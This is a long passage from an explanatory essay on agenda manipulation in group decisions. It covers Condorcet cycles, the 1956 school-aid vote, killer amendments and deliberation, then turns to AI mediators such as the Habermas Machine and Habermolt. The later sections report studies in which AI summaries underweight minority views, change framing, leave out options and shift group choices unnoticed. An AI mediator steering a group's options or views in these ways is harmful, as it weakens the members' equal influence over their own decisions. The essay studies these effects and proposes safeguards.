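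A Condorcet winner can also lose when it is on the ballot. The invented flying club lost its medium aircraft because of the way the chair grouped the options. Voters can produce a similar result without controlling the agenda, as in this case adapted from Nurmi. Three legislators are considering a bill, an amended version of it and no bill at all:

- Legislator 1: amended bill, original bill, no bill
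- Legislator 2: original bill, no bill, amended bill
- Legislator 3: no bill, original bill, amended bill

The original bill beats both alternatives. The legislators vote first on the amendment and then on whether to pass the result, so the original bill passes if everyone votes sincerely. Legislator 3 likes the amended bill least but votes for the amendment, and it succeeds with legislator 1's help. The amended bill then loses to no bill, which is what legislator 3 wanted. It seems fair to say that legislator 3 diverted the group, although legislator 1 could have prevented it by voting against the amendment.

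However, the defeat of a Condorcet winner doesn't prove that anyone steered the group, because a voting method can produce that result on its own. *BallotRank* (2026) discusses two American elections in which the Condorcet winner lost under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. One of these candidates was Andy Montroll, who ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont.

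### How often majorities form a cycle

Riker's defence would cover most agenda setters if most groups had cycles. Suppose each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options. Of the 216 combinations of rankings, 12 produce a cycle, or one in 18. The chance is higher with more options or more voters.

But real people's rankings aren't random. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, points out that cycles are most common when all rankings are assumed to be equally likely. With even a slight departure from that assumption, cycles become less likely as the number of voters grows. People live in the same world and have much the same basic needs, so some of their preferences will be similar.

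Researchers can check this with ranked ballots, by using each voter's ranking to work out how every pair of options would have fared in a two-way vote. *BallotRank* reports these results:

| Ballots | Number of votes held | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

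Only two of the American elections and 14 of the Scottish ones had no Condorcet winner, and the cause even then may be a tie rather than a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) studied a large collection of rankings that included sports results and comparisons of cities. In 86 per cent of them one option beat all the others, and in another 8 per cent at least one option tied with a rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 per cent every option lost to some other, which is possible only if there is a cycle. Only 37 per cent of the city rankings had an option that beat all the others.

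These figures come mostly from large electorates or from rankings that weren't votes, so they may be a poor guide to committees. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) says there was too little research to know how common cycles are in elections of different sizes. The online polls may be a better guide to small groups. About a quarter of them had no Condorcet winner, though ties are also more likely when few people vote. Ballots also can't show how people would have ranked an option that was left off the list.

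Still, the evidence suggests that when people choose between candidates for office, there is nearly always one who would beat the rest. An agenda setter who defeats that candidate can't claim that the group had no preference. Ingham describes this reply to Riker, which Mackie has developed furthest, as a challenge to Riker's factual premise.

Part of Riker's argument doesn't rely on cycles. In a 2019 work quoted in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Ingham argues that Arrow's theorem threatens populism "even if majority preference cycles never occur". People could still disagree about which voting method is right. Mackie replies that the usual methods give different results in made-up examples but tend to agree when applied to real preferences. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) supports this for one method, finding that American ranked-choice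 elections almost always chose the Condorcet winner.

### The school-aid bill of 1956

Riker's claim that clever politicians exploit cycles rests on historical cases. The most disputed is the US House of Representatives' vote in July 1956 on a bill to help states pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed to deny the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation. The House adopted the Powell amendment by 225 votes to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

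Riker explained this by dividing the House into three blocs. Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells the story, and the preferences he needed were these:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

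If any two blocs make a majority, the preferences form the same cycle as in the three-voter committee. The original bill beats no bill, the amended bill beats the original, and no bill beats the amended bill. Since the House decides on amendments before it votes on the bill, the final vote is between the amended bill and no bill, and no bill wins. On this reading, nobody had to misrepresent anything. Powell may have wanted integrated schools, and the Republicans did prefer the amended bill to the original.

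Riker changed this explanation. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, identifies two versions. In the earlier one, Riker allowed that there might have been a natural cycle, or that opponents of school aid might have voted strategically for the amendment to sink the bill, much as legislator 3 did. In the later one, he dropped the natural cycle and revised his estimates of what members wanted.

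Riker also had to explain why the northern Democrats didn't save the bill by voting against the amendment. They could have done so, and the danger was easy to see. *Powell's Amendments*, a 1963 article in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, called the game "familiar" and its rules "simple". Riker argued that the members' constituents constrained them. A northern member who voted against the amendment to save school aid would have had to explain the plan to voters who might see only a vote against desegregation.

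Mackie thinks the events of 1957 refute this answer. The same issues came up again, and members who hadn't voted strategically in 1956 now did, opposing the desegregation amendment. If their constituents had made this impossible in 1956, it is hard to see why it was possible a year later. The members may have learned from the first defeat, as the groups in Eckel and Holt's experiment learned from repeated meetings, but that would mean inexperience, not their constituents, had held them back.

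According to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, the House rejected the amendment to the 1957 bill, but the bill still died when members struck out its enacting clause, the words that would have given it legal force. This suggests that school aid could fail without an amendment like Powell's, but it is only indirect evidence about 1956 because there was an election in between.

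The deeper disagreement is about whether a majority ever wanted the original bill. The House didn't vote on passing it without the amendment, so the voting record doesn't show whether one did. The amended bill lost by 30 votes. With the same members voting, the original would have passed if at least 16 of those who voted no had supported it and everyone who voted yes had still done so. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Mackie all doubted Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported the original bill.

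Riker's side later found better evidence than guesses about members' views based on other votes. Party leaders privately poll their members before important votes, in what Evans's *Growing the Vote* calls whip counts. In 2003, Evans and colleagues reported a count taken when members expected a simple vote on the school bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (2006), enough southern Democrats said yes or leaned that way for the bill to pass easily. Finocchiaro and Jenkins regard this as solid support for Riker, but some members may have told their leaders what the leaders wanted to hear.

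Whether anyone diverted the House depends on which account is right:

| What the members wanted | Best option | Was the House diverted? |
|---|---|---|
| The three blocs had the preferences in Riker's cycle and voted sincerely | None | There was no best option to divert it from |
| A majority preferred the original bill to both alternatives, but some opponents of aid voted for an amendment they disliked | Original bill | Yes |
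| No majority wanted the original bill | No bill | No, because it would have rejected the bill anyway |

The cycle is therefore the account on which Riker could best defend the bill's opponents. The charge that they thwarted a majority is strongest if there was no cycle and they voted for the amendment only to defeat the bill.

### The search for other killer amendments

*Democracy Defended* argues in eight of its 18 chapters that manipulation is rare in real politics. Mackie claims only that nobody has shown a case where agenda manipulation succeeded, not that it is impossible. Dowding calls these historical chapters the finest part of the book, but thinks they don't refute Riker's theoretical argument.

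One way to look for more cases is to search systematically for killer amendments, which cause a bill to fail when a majority had supported it. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, an amendment is a killer only if the original bill would beat the status quo, the amended bill would beat the original, and the status quo would beat the amended bill. Together these conditions form a cycle. The first condition excludes bills that would have failed without the amendment.

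Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004 for killer amendments. The House rejected 134 measures on final passage, 26 of which it had earlier amended by a recorded vote. They then used scores that place members on two dimensions according to how they usually vote. If the same division explained the votes on both the amendment and the bill, the amendment had probably just made the bill stronger or weaker, but if the coalitions changed, it might have brought in a second issue. This left eight possible killer amendments, and after reading accounts from the time, they judged at most five likely, including Powell's.

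One of the others, an amendment to a 1983 spending bill, restricted the use of health-benefit funds for abortions. Republicans already opposed the bill, and once the House adopted the amendment, enough liberal Democrats abandoned the bill to defeat it. But the sponsor may have cared more about abortion than about killing the bill. If so, the House lost a bill that a majority might have passed, without anyone setting out to divert it.

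Five cases in more than fifty years is few, although Riker's theory may not need many. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003) starts from the premise that killer amendments should always fail in theory, because a bill's supporters can vote strategically against them. It adds two cases from the Reconstruction era, after the American Civil War. All five amendments that earlier researchers had proposed as killers, including Powell's, concerned race, and members feared that their constituents would not forgive a strategic vote on that issue. In one case, about money for the College of William and Mary, Congress voted on the original bill two months after the amended one failed, but historians have no such vote for Powell's amendment.

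The search could also miss cases. If leaders withdraw a bill because they expect a killer amendment, there is no vote to find. All the likely killer amendments that Finocchiaro and Jenkins found date from before the mid-1980s, and since then the majority party's leaders have tightened their control over which amendments reach the floor. That control protects bills, but it is also agenda setting. A leader who blocks an amendment that a majority wants has kept an option off the ballot, much as the school board did with its budget of 50. The rarity of killer amendments is therefore good evidence that groups are seldom manipulated through them, but it may partly result from leaders manipulating the agenda.

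### Can discussion give a group a best option?

Discussion might remove a group's cycle. If the members come to judge the options on one scale, their preferences can become single-peaked, like those of the school board's voters. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that an odd number of voters with such preferences always has a Condorcet winner. With an even number, there is always at least one option that no other option beats.

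John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that discussion could help bring members' preferences closer to a single shared dimension by giving people new facts and arguments and making them reflect on preferences they have to justify to others. In 2013 List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported evidence that deliberation has this effect. Members can still prefer different options as long as they agree on what they are disagreeing about.

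But several dimensions may be available. Suppose A, B and C are the three library sites, and discussion leads the committee to focus on one feature of them. Each voter keeps the same first choice, but one voter reverses their second and third choices to fit the shared scale:

| What the discussion settles on | Order of the sites on that scale | Who changes, and to what | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
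| How much to spend | A, B, C | Voter 3, to C, B, A | B |
| Distance from the centre | A, C, B | Voter 1, to A, C, B | C |
| Size of the building | B, A, C | Voter 2, to B, A, C | A |

The site in the middle of the scale wins each time, so whoever decides which feature the committee discusses can choose the winner, just as the chair could by ordering the votes. This result is harder to challenge, because once the voters see the choice as a question of size, A beats both alternatives and so wins under any order of votes. A then looks like what the group wanted all along.

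Körösényi argues that there is no objective basis for making one issue or dimension central. If he is right, discussion may only move the steering to an earlier stage. But this is manipulation only if someone does the steering. If three people talk freely and find that size matters most to all of them, the winner depends on that dimension, but nobody has chosen the dimension for them. It is different if a facilitator who knows their rankings hands out a briefing about size alone.

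How reliably discussion has this effect is also uncertain. Mackie accepts most of Dryzek and List's argument but describes the evidence on the benefits of discussion as mixed at best. People who all want to end a war, for example, may cooperate less well after learning that one of them is a pacifist and another wants the army free for a new conquest. Mackie thinks democracies need discussion mainly because people owe each other reasons for decisions that bind them all, and that they would owe these reasons even if discussion didn't narrow their disagreements.

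### What to measure a diversion against

The Condorcet winner is the most obvious baseline because it doesn't depend on the order of votes. It can still be a poor guide to what a group should choose. In an example from Mackie, 51 voters rank the options A > B > C, 35 rank them B > C > A, and 14 rank them C > B > A. A is the Condorcet winner, although 49 of the 100 voters rank it last and everyone ranks B first or second. A chair who gets B chosen has diverted the majority, but perhaps to an option the group has more reason to accept.

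A cycle has no Condorcet winner, so Mackie proposes centrality instead, the idea that the result should be as close as practicable to what the most people want. With many voters spread over two issues, majorities may cycle only among options near the middle, so a result far from the middle can still be a diversion. William Bianco and colleagues, whom Mackie cites, found that the uncovered set correctly predicted 93 per cent of majority decisions in a series of earlier experiments. The uncovered set doesn't help with the three-voter committee, because it contains all three of the committee's options.

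Another baseline is the result under a randomly drawn agenda. If everyone in the three-voter committee votes sincerely, bringing in A last raises A's chance of winning from one in three to certainty. We can therefore measure how much the chair changed the odds, even though Riker was right that nobody can say which option the committee would have chosen. The chair of the invented flying club raised the small aircraft's chance by the same amount, and also defeated a Condorcet winner.

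Drawing lots for the order can't reveal that an option is missing. If the school board's voters can only choose between 79 and 20, shuffling the order makes no difference. The draw would also have to decide who makes the proposal. If lots decided which of the five voters could propose a budget against the fallback of 20, each could get their own ideal passed, so the result would be between 30 and 70, with an average of 50. The board's 79 is outside that range. Mackie makes a loosely similar suggestion, that equal access to the agenda could remedy whatever agenda control there is.

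The last baseline is the result under an agenda that the members would have approved. It handles the missing budget well, since all five voters would rather have had 70 on the ballot than 79. It also allows a group to choose a rule that isn't neutral, such as Congress's rule of voting on amendments before the bill itself. Under a random-draw baseline, that rule would count as a distortion even if the members had good reasons to adopt it.

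However, people who can foresee where each agenda leads will disagree about agendas as they do about options. In the three-voter committee with sincere voting, approving the order that ends with A amounts to approving A, so majority preferences form the same cycle over the orders as over the options. The baseline therefore works only if we ask what the members would have approved before they knew who would benefit. They might well have chosen to draw lots or follow a fixed rule, but it is hard to prove which.

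The baselines can disagree about the same case:

| Case | Condorcet winner | Randomly drawn agenda | Agenda approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair orders the votes to get A | No diversion, because there is none | A's chance rises from a third to certainty | A diversion if the members would have chosen lots |
| Flying club buys the small aircraft | A diversion from medium | Small's chance rises from a third to certainty | Probably a diversion |
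| Board gets a budget of 79 | A diversion from 50 | A diversion only if the draw includes who proposes | A diversion |
| Secretary raises noise and omits air quality | No diversion, because a majority now opposes the pump | No help, because there is only one vote | A diversion if the members would have wanted to hear about both |

The secretary's case is hardest for anyone who relies on the Condorcet winner. With only two options, whichever one the majority prefers when they vote is the Condorcet winner, however the members came to prefer it. We could instead use the preferences they would have had after a full discussion, but then we have to decide what a full discussion includes. Asking what agenda the members would have approved makes this easier, because they could have agreed beforehand that the secretary should report every effect on their flats, without knowing what those effects would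 be.

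## AI mediators that choose statements, options and issues

An AI mediator that drafts and selects a group's statements can do the secretary's job and much of the chair's. The members may then vote freely and fully understand the statements on the list, even though no person chose them.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A team mostly at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine from large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. Its name comes from the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. It works like this:

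1. The organisers choose a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. Each participant writes a short opinion in private, usually with reasons.
3. One model uses the opinions to write 16 drafts of a group statement.
4. A second model predicts, from each participant's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
5. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 3 to 5 to get several statements.
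6. The participants rank these statements, and the same rule picks a winner.
7. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write new statements, and the participants rank those. Finally they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares every draft with every other, so there is no order of votes for anyone to arrange. If the predicted rankings contain a Condorcet winner, it wins, and if they contain a cycle, the rule settles it by the size of the majorities. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, as A and D did in Nurmi's plurality example. The chair of the three-voter committee would have no power here. What remains is control over the list and the issues:

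| Stage | Who decides | Kind of selection |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The organisers | Issues |
| The 16 drafts | The drafting model | List of options, and issues too, since a draft can leave out someone's reasons |
| The cut from 16 drafts to one | Predicted rankings and a fixed rule | List of options |
| The vote on the surviving statements | The participants | None |
| The revision after the critiques | The drafting model | List of options and issues |

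In the trial, a model also helped choose the questions. It wrote 10,000 from 175 examples, and the researchers kept about 5,500.

Participants never see each other's opinions or critiques. This protects them from social pressure, but they learn each other's reasons only through the statements. The secretary of the housing co-operative could leave the air out of the briefing but couldn't stop a member from bringing it up. In this design, a member's point reaches the others only if the drafting model includes it and that draft is selected.

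### What the trial showed

In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator, with a large bonus for writing the statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, which used the machine alone, Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

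People's opinions changed, so the result wasn't just a new way of counting fixed preferences. The AI may not have caused the change, though, because opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won.

Two results help in judging whether the AI steered people. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further when the statements leaned in the same direction, which counts against a simple slant in the AI. They also found that first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent, about in proportion to their numbers, and that revised statements gave them 36 per cent.

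The minority result is reassuring about how much weight each side gets, but less so about which issues the statement covers. The researchers placed each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree" and worked out how far the group statement leaned each way. Two statements can sit at the same point on that line and give different reasons. If the co-operative had used the machine, a statement could have given opponents of the heat pump their full weight without mentioning noise.

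Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss the system's weak points without running a new trial. They report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. But the 2024 system only avoided suggesting exactly the same draft twice, and did not ensure that the drafts covered a range of views. They also warn that the second model may badly predict the rankings of some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, in which case the system would in effect cast the wrong vote for them.

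They suggest handling large groups in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for agreement at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But whoever assigns the seats would have the same power as Plott and Merlob's administrator. If nine people sit at three tables of three and each table adopts its majority's view, four people seated in pairs at two of the tables can win both tables and then the final round. Random seating would stop anyone from arranging this.

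### A unanimous choice from the wrong list

Suppose five residents are deciding how many days a week to close their high street to cars. Each likes a plan less the further it is from their ideal. The mediator shows them three drafts, which propose zero, three and seven days. The table gives each plan's distance from their ideals:

| Resident | Ideal | Zero days | Three days | Seven days | Four days (never drafted) |
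|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All five prefer three days to both of the other drafts, so any sensible voting rule will choose it. But residents 3, 4 and 5 prefer four days, which would have been the Condorcet winner had it been among the drafts. No member reasoned badly and the count was fair, and the result could have been the same with perfect predictions.

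The group's unanimity makes the gap harder to spot. If the mediator had shown zero, four and seven days, four would have won, but resident 1 would have been indifferent between four and zero. Anyone who judged the mediator by how strongly the group supported one draft would therefore favour the list that left out the majority's preferred plan.

Three days has some merit, since it leaves nobody more than one day from their ideal, while four days leaves resident 1 two days away. But the residents never got to weigh this advantage against what the majority wanted.

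Residents 3, 4 and 5 can use their critiques to ask for an extra day, and the next drafts may include it. The 2024 results suggest that first lists often lack something people want. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised winner to the first winner in 64 to 68 per cent of comparisons. In a further experiment, people ranked statements from the usual system higher than those from a version that ignored the critiques. Critiques help less when nobody in the group has thought of the missing option.

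### Polis, generative social choice and Habermolt

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, selects statements differently. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike and highlights points of agreement and division. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes this kind of selection as assuming that a statement represents a group if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. A resident can add "four days" to the list even if no model generates it. But the software still affects which statements get attention, and an issue that matters a great deal to one cluster of voters and not at all to the others is unlikely to look like common ground.

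Sara Fish and colleagues proposed generative social choice, a framework for finding a list of statements that represents the population proportionally. Language models write new statements and predict who would support them. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a pilot with hundreds of participants that produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. When the list has five statements, a group that shares a view and makes up about a fifth of the population has a good claim to one of them. This protects sizeable minorities better than a single statement does, but a group that makes up only a twentieth of the population still has no claim to one.

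*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that takes people further out of the process. An AI agent interviews a user, keeps notes on their views and then deliberates on their behalf. The agent can decide which discussions to join, write the user's opinion, propose a group statement and rank everyone else's proposals. The platform then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner. Software can therefore control the list of proposals and the issues at nearly every stage, and users may not know which discussions their agents have joined.

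The agents' opinions were rather alike, even though letting every agent propose statements should in principle produce a varied list. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are as similar as possible, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that an agent's opinions can reflect the model's tendencies instead of what its users think.

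Users can correct anything their agents write, but only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. A weekly email shows each user something their agent did, to help them catch mistakes. Another model chooses what to show based on how likely the agent is to have misrepresented the user, so software also selects which mistakes users see.

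Somebody also has to choose the voting rule, and that choice alone can decide the result, as the example of the nine voters showed. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to apply a rule and its authority to choose one. In its tests, giving the model that authority didn't determine the outcome. A group that lets a model choose the rule may therefore not know what outcome it has agreed to.

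### What summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinion. In one part of the study, researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. They also asked each person whether their opinion differed from most people's. A separate judge model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

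People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For opinions that the researchers' software picked out as unusual in content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen opinions, the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Some people who thought they were in the minority wrote much the same as others, and some people made unusual points without realising it, such as the person who thought tariffs were good for public discussion of race.

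These gaps are small, but an average can hide a serious loss. If most opinions score about 0.6, a gap of 0.06 could mean that summaries cover every minority opinion slightly less well, or that they drop one in ten completely. The second would matter more to someone like the member with asthma. The judge model's scores also had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own ratings.

Summaries can also change the emphasis of what they keep. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of media interviews and product reviews with the originals. Most of the models tested changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in 14.5 to 16 per cent of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. Those models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

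Such changes can affect what readers think. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on public issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position compared with those who saw none. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects on opinions of products among 278 people, who often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking participants whether a mediator swayed them is a poor way to find out. But both experiments tested individuals, and members of a group can correct each other.

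### Whether mediators move groups

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about groups. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three discussed for five minutes how to split money between three charities, and then each member chose a split. In the larger study, 225 groups did this task without a facilitator, with an AI that mainly summarised, and with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

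Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the allocation of money changed. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points less with the other. Transcripts show that the facilitators repeated members' proposals, including unusual ones, which may have shifted the allocations by making those proposals seem more reasonable. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although participation was no more equal. Parisi and colleagues treat the shifts as exploratory because they hadn't designed the studies to measure them.

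A mediator can also change many people's minds without pushing them all the same way. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1 per cent of people changed their rating of a policy after reflecting with an AI, compared with 23.0 and 17.4 per cent in two other conditions. Over the whole experiment, average opinion moved no further with the AI than in the other two conditions. This is evidence against a consistent slant, but the result of a close vote could still depend on which individuals changed their minds.

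*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes a test with 281 groups whose members each knew different facts about cities that might host a sporting event. An AI facilitator got them to share more of the facts, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected which city they chose. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), however, found that AI facilitation can improve the performance of groups of three strangers, even when the AI doesn't know the right answer.

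Keeping a minority's view in the discussion may not be enough for it to affect the decision. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some of them, an AI argued against the emerging majority or passed on the junior's points. Across all conditions, 80 per cent of decisions matched the seniors' preference. The seniors discounted messages they thought came from an AI, so the junior's view reached the group but had little influence.

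Statements can also lose detail as a group moves toward agreement. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that groups with a high proportion of AI agents converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions. On Habermolt, the statements that best represented the agents were usually too vague for a policymaker to act on. A vague statement can win broad support by leaving out the details that people would have argued about, and whoever carries out the decision then has to settle them.

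None of these studies separates agenda effects from persuasion. The charity experiment comes close, but all three charities stayed on the list in every condition, and the researchers measured what members themselves chose after talking. The results therefore show changes in people's preferences, perhaps because of what the facilitators emphasised. The Habermas Machine trial didn't hold opinions fixed while varying which drafts were available.

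An experiment could do this by asking participants to rank a large set of drafts privately, including some that the mediator would later leave out. The researchers would then give different groups different short lists, hold votes and ask everyone to rank the full set again. If the winner changed but the rankings didn't, the short list would have caused the change. If the rankings changed too, the researchers could use the first rankings to work out how much of the result came from the list alone.

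### A mediator with no purpose of its own

The residents might never have seen the four-day plan because the drafting model tends to write two extremes and a compromise, and nobody has noticed. Or an organiser who dislikes long closures might have deleted the draft. The residents see the same list and vote the same way in both cases.

On most of the accounts of manipulation discussed so far, only the second case involves a manipulator. Whitfield's definition requires hidden intentions, which a system without intentions can't have. Noggle's requires a view about what is relevant, which the system may also lack. On these accounts, the accidental gap is more like a misprint on a ballot paper, which may be a good reason to hold the vote again but isn't manipulation.

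Jessica Pepp and colleagues have explored a looser sense in which machines might manipulate people. The idea could be developed to say that a machine manipulates when its influence works as a manipulator's would, whatever produced it. A practical advantage is that the residents wouldn't have to prove what anyone intended. But without a further condition, this definition is too broad. It would include drawing lots, which also determines a result without anyone's reasons playing a part, even though drawing lots was a remedy for the chair's power in the three-voter committee.

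The looser sense could also require that the system influences people as it does because that influence works. Training can make this true, since it strengthens whatever produces the responses that the designers reward. This requirement would bring the looser sense close to Klenk's account, on which manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons.

The Habermas Machine is a mixed case under that account. It chooses drafts mainly by how much people are likely to agree with them, but its designers also used participants' ratings of argument quality in training, so they paid some attention to reasons. A company that trained a mediator only to please its users would look more careless, especially now that the charity experiment has shown that users can like a facilitator that changes where their money goes without making participation more equal.

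The word "careless" applies more naturally to the company than to the software. Klenk's later word, "indifference", suggests something that could have cared, and a program of this kind could not. The designers, however, chose what to reward and how many drafts to produce. Klenk's charge fits them well if they knew that the lists lacked variety and did nothing because approval ratings were high, but if they tested for gaps and missed one, they made an honest mistake.

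Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that nobody was careless. One company trains the model, another builds the platform, a council official writes the question, and none of them could have foreseen the missing draft. The residents may still have a complaint, because a mediator, unlike a fair lottery, doesn't give every option the same chance. The summaries that covered minority opinions worse than randomly chosen ones show this. If a procedure regularly gives some people's views less chance of reaching the list, those people have less influence, and they can object on grounds of political equality without having to identify a manipulator.

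So the accidental gap is probably best described as a fault in the procedure. Designers who ignore such faults because users are satisfied come closer to manipulation, and the organiser who deletes the draft comes closest. Calling all three cases manipulation would make it harder to say who should do what about each.

### What each safeguard can fix

Publishing the rules for selecting statements protects most against manipulation by the organiser, so it addresses the concern of those who think manipulation depends on a concealed purpose. If everyone knows the system writes 16 drafts and keeps the predicted winner, an organiser can't quietly delete one without breaking a public rule. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make such choices explicit so that people can judge them and perhaps consent to them. If the members consent before they see any drafts, the rule can also be regarded, to some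 extent, as an agenda they approved in advance.

However, residents could read an accurate description of the rules and still not learn that the four-day plan was missing. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation. Publishing the rejected drafts and predicted rankings would be more useful. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, which would help anyone whose views the model had predicted wrongly. They also warn that participants may learn to skew the results by misstating their opinions. Publishing the predictions might make that easier.

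Letting participants add options reduces the mediator's control of the list. Resident 3, 4 or 5 could propose four days, and it would win. This answers the complaint that the mediator has, intentionally or not, taken over a decision that belongs to the members. But it only works if people add options, and few Habermolt users did. And as Nurmi noted, a new option can create a cycle, so strategic members could also use an open list to manipulate the outcome.

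People could also do the drafting themselves and use the AI to test their ideas. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a teaching tool in which users write and revise a policy while a model predicts how 90 interviewed people would respond. The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions about 82 per cent of the time. In a test with 44 students, those who could also hear the interviewees' reasons wrote statements that acknowledged more viewpoints. The students weren't making a decision together, so the test shows only that people can draft with this sort of help.

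Using several independent mediators protects better against one designer's mistakes or one organiser's interference than against a fault that all the models share. Agents hosted outside Habermolt, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar to one another as the platform's own agents did. Someone must also combine the mediators' lists, and that person becomes the agenda setter. The method is more promising if each side of a dispute chooses its own mediator, because members would then hear competing selections of issues, which should weaken the effect of each.

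Rerunning the process with different sets of drafts can show whether the result depended on the list. Suppose the high street mediator drew three plans at random from the eight possible ones, which range from zero to seven days. Of the 56 possible lists, four days would win on all 21 that include it, and three days would win on 15 of the others. The residents could then hold a final vote between the winners. If the preferences formed a cycle, reruns would show that too, and the group could use a rule it had agreed on beforehand or draw lots.

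This addresses whether anyone or anything diverted the group, but a real mediator can't draw from a complete list. If the model never writes "four days", running it 100 times won't help. The reruns need different instructions and models, as well as suggestions from members. Low and colleagues found that just asking a model to be specific raised AI judges' ratings of how easily a policymaker could act on its statements. The average rose from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 with one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 with another.

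However, when a model wrote 15 deliberately different statements and the agents ranked them, AI judges found the winner less representative than Habermolt's usual winner. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, but it suggests that groups should use varied lists to check a result, and not assume that the most varied list will produce the best statement.

Someone who thinks that only a person's reasoning can be manipulated will worry more about what the statements leave out than about the list itself. For them, the most useful safeguard is to let members read the original opinions, where they can find issues that the statements omit. This may make agreement harder to reach, since groups in the Habermas Machine trial that only read each other's opinions didn't converge. A group could keep some of the benefits of both methods by ranking the statements first, then reading the opinions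 before a final vote. If support for the winning statement then fell sharply, it must have depended partly on what people hadn't read.
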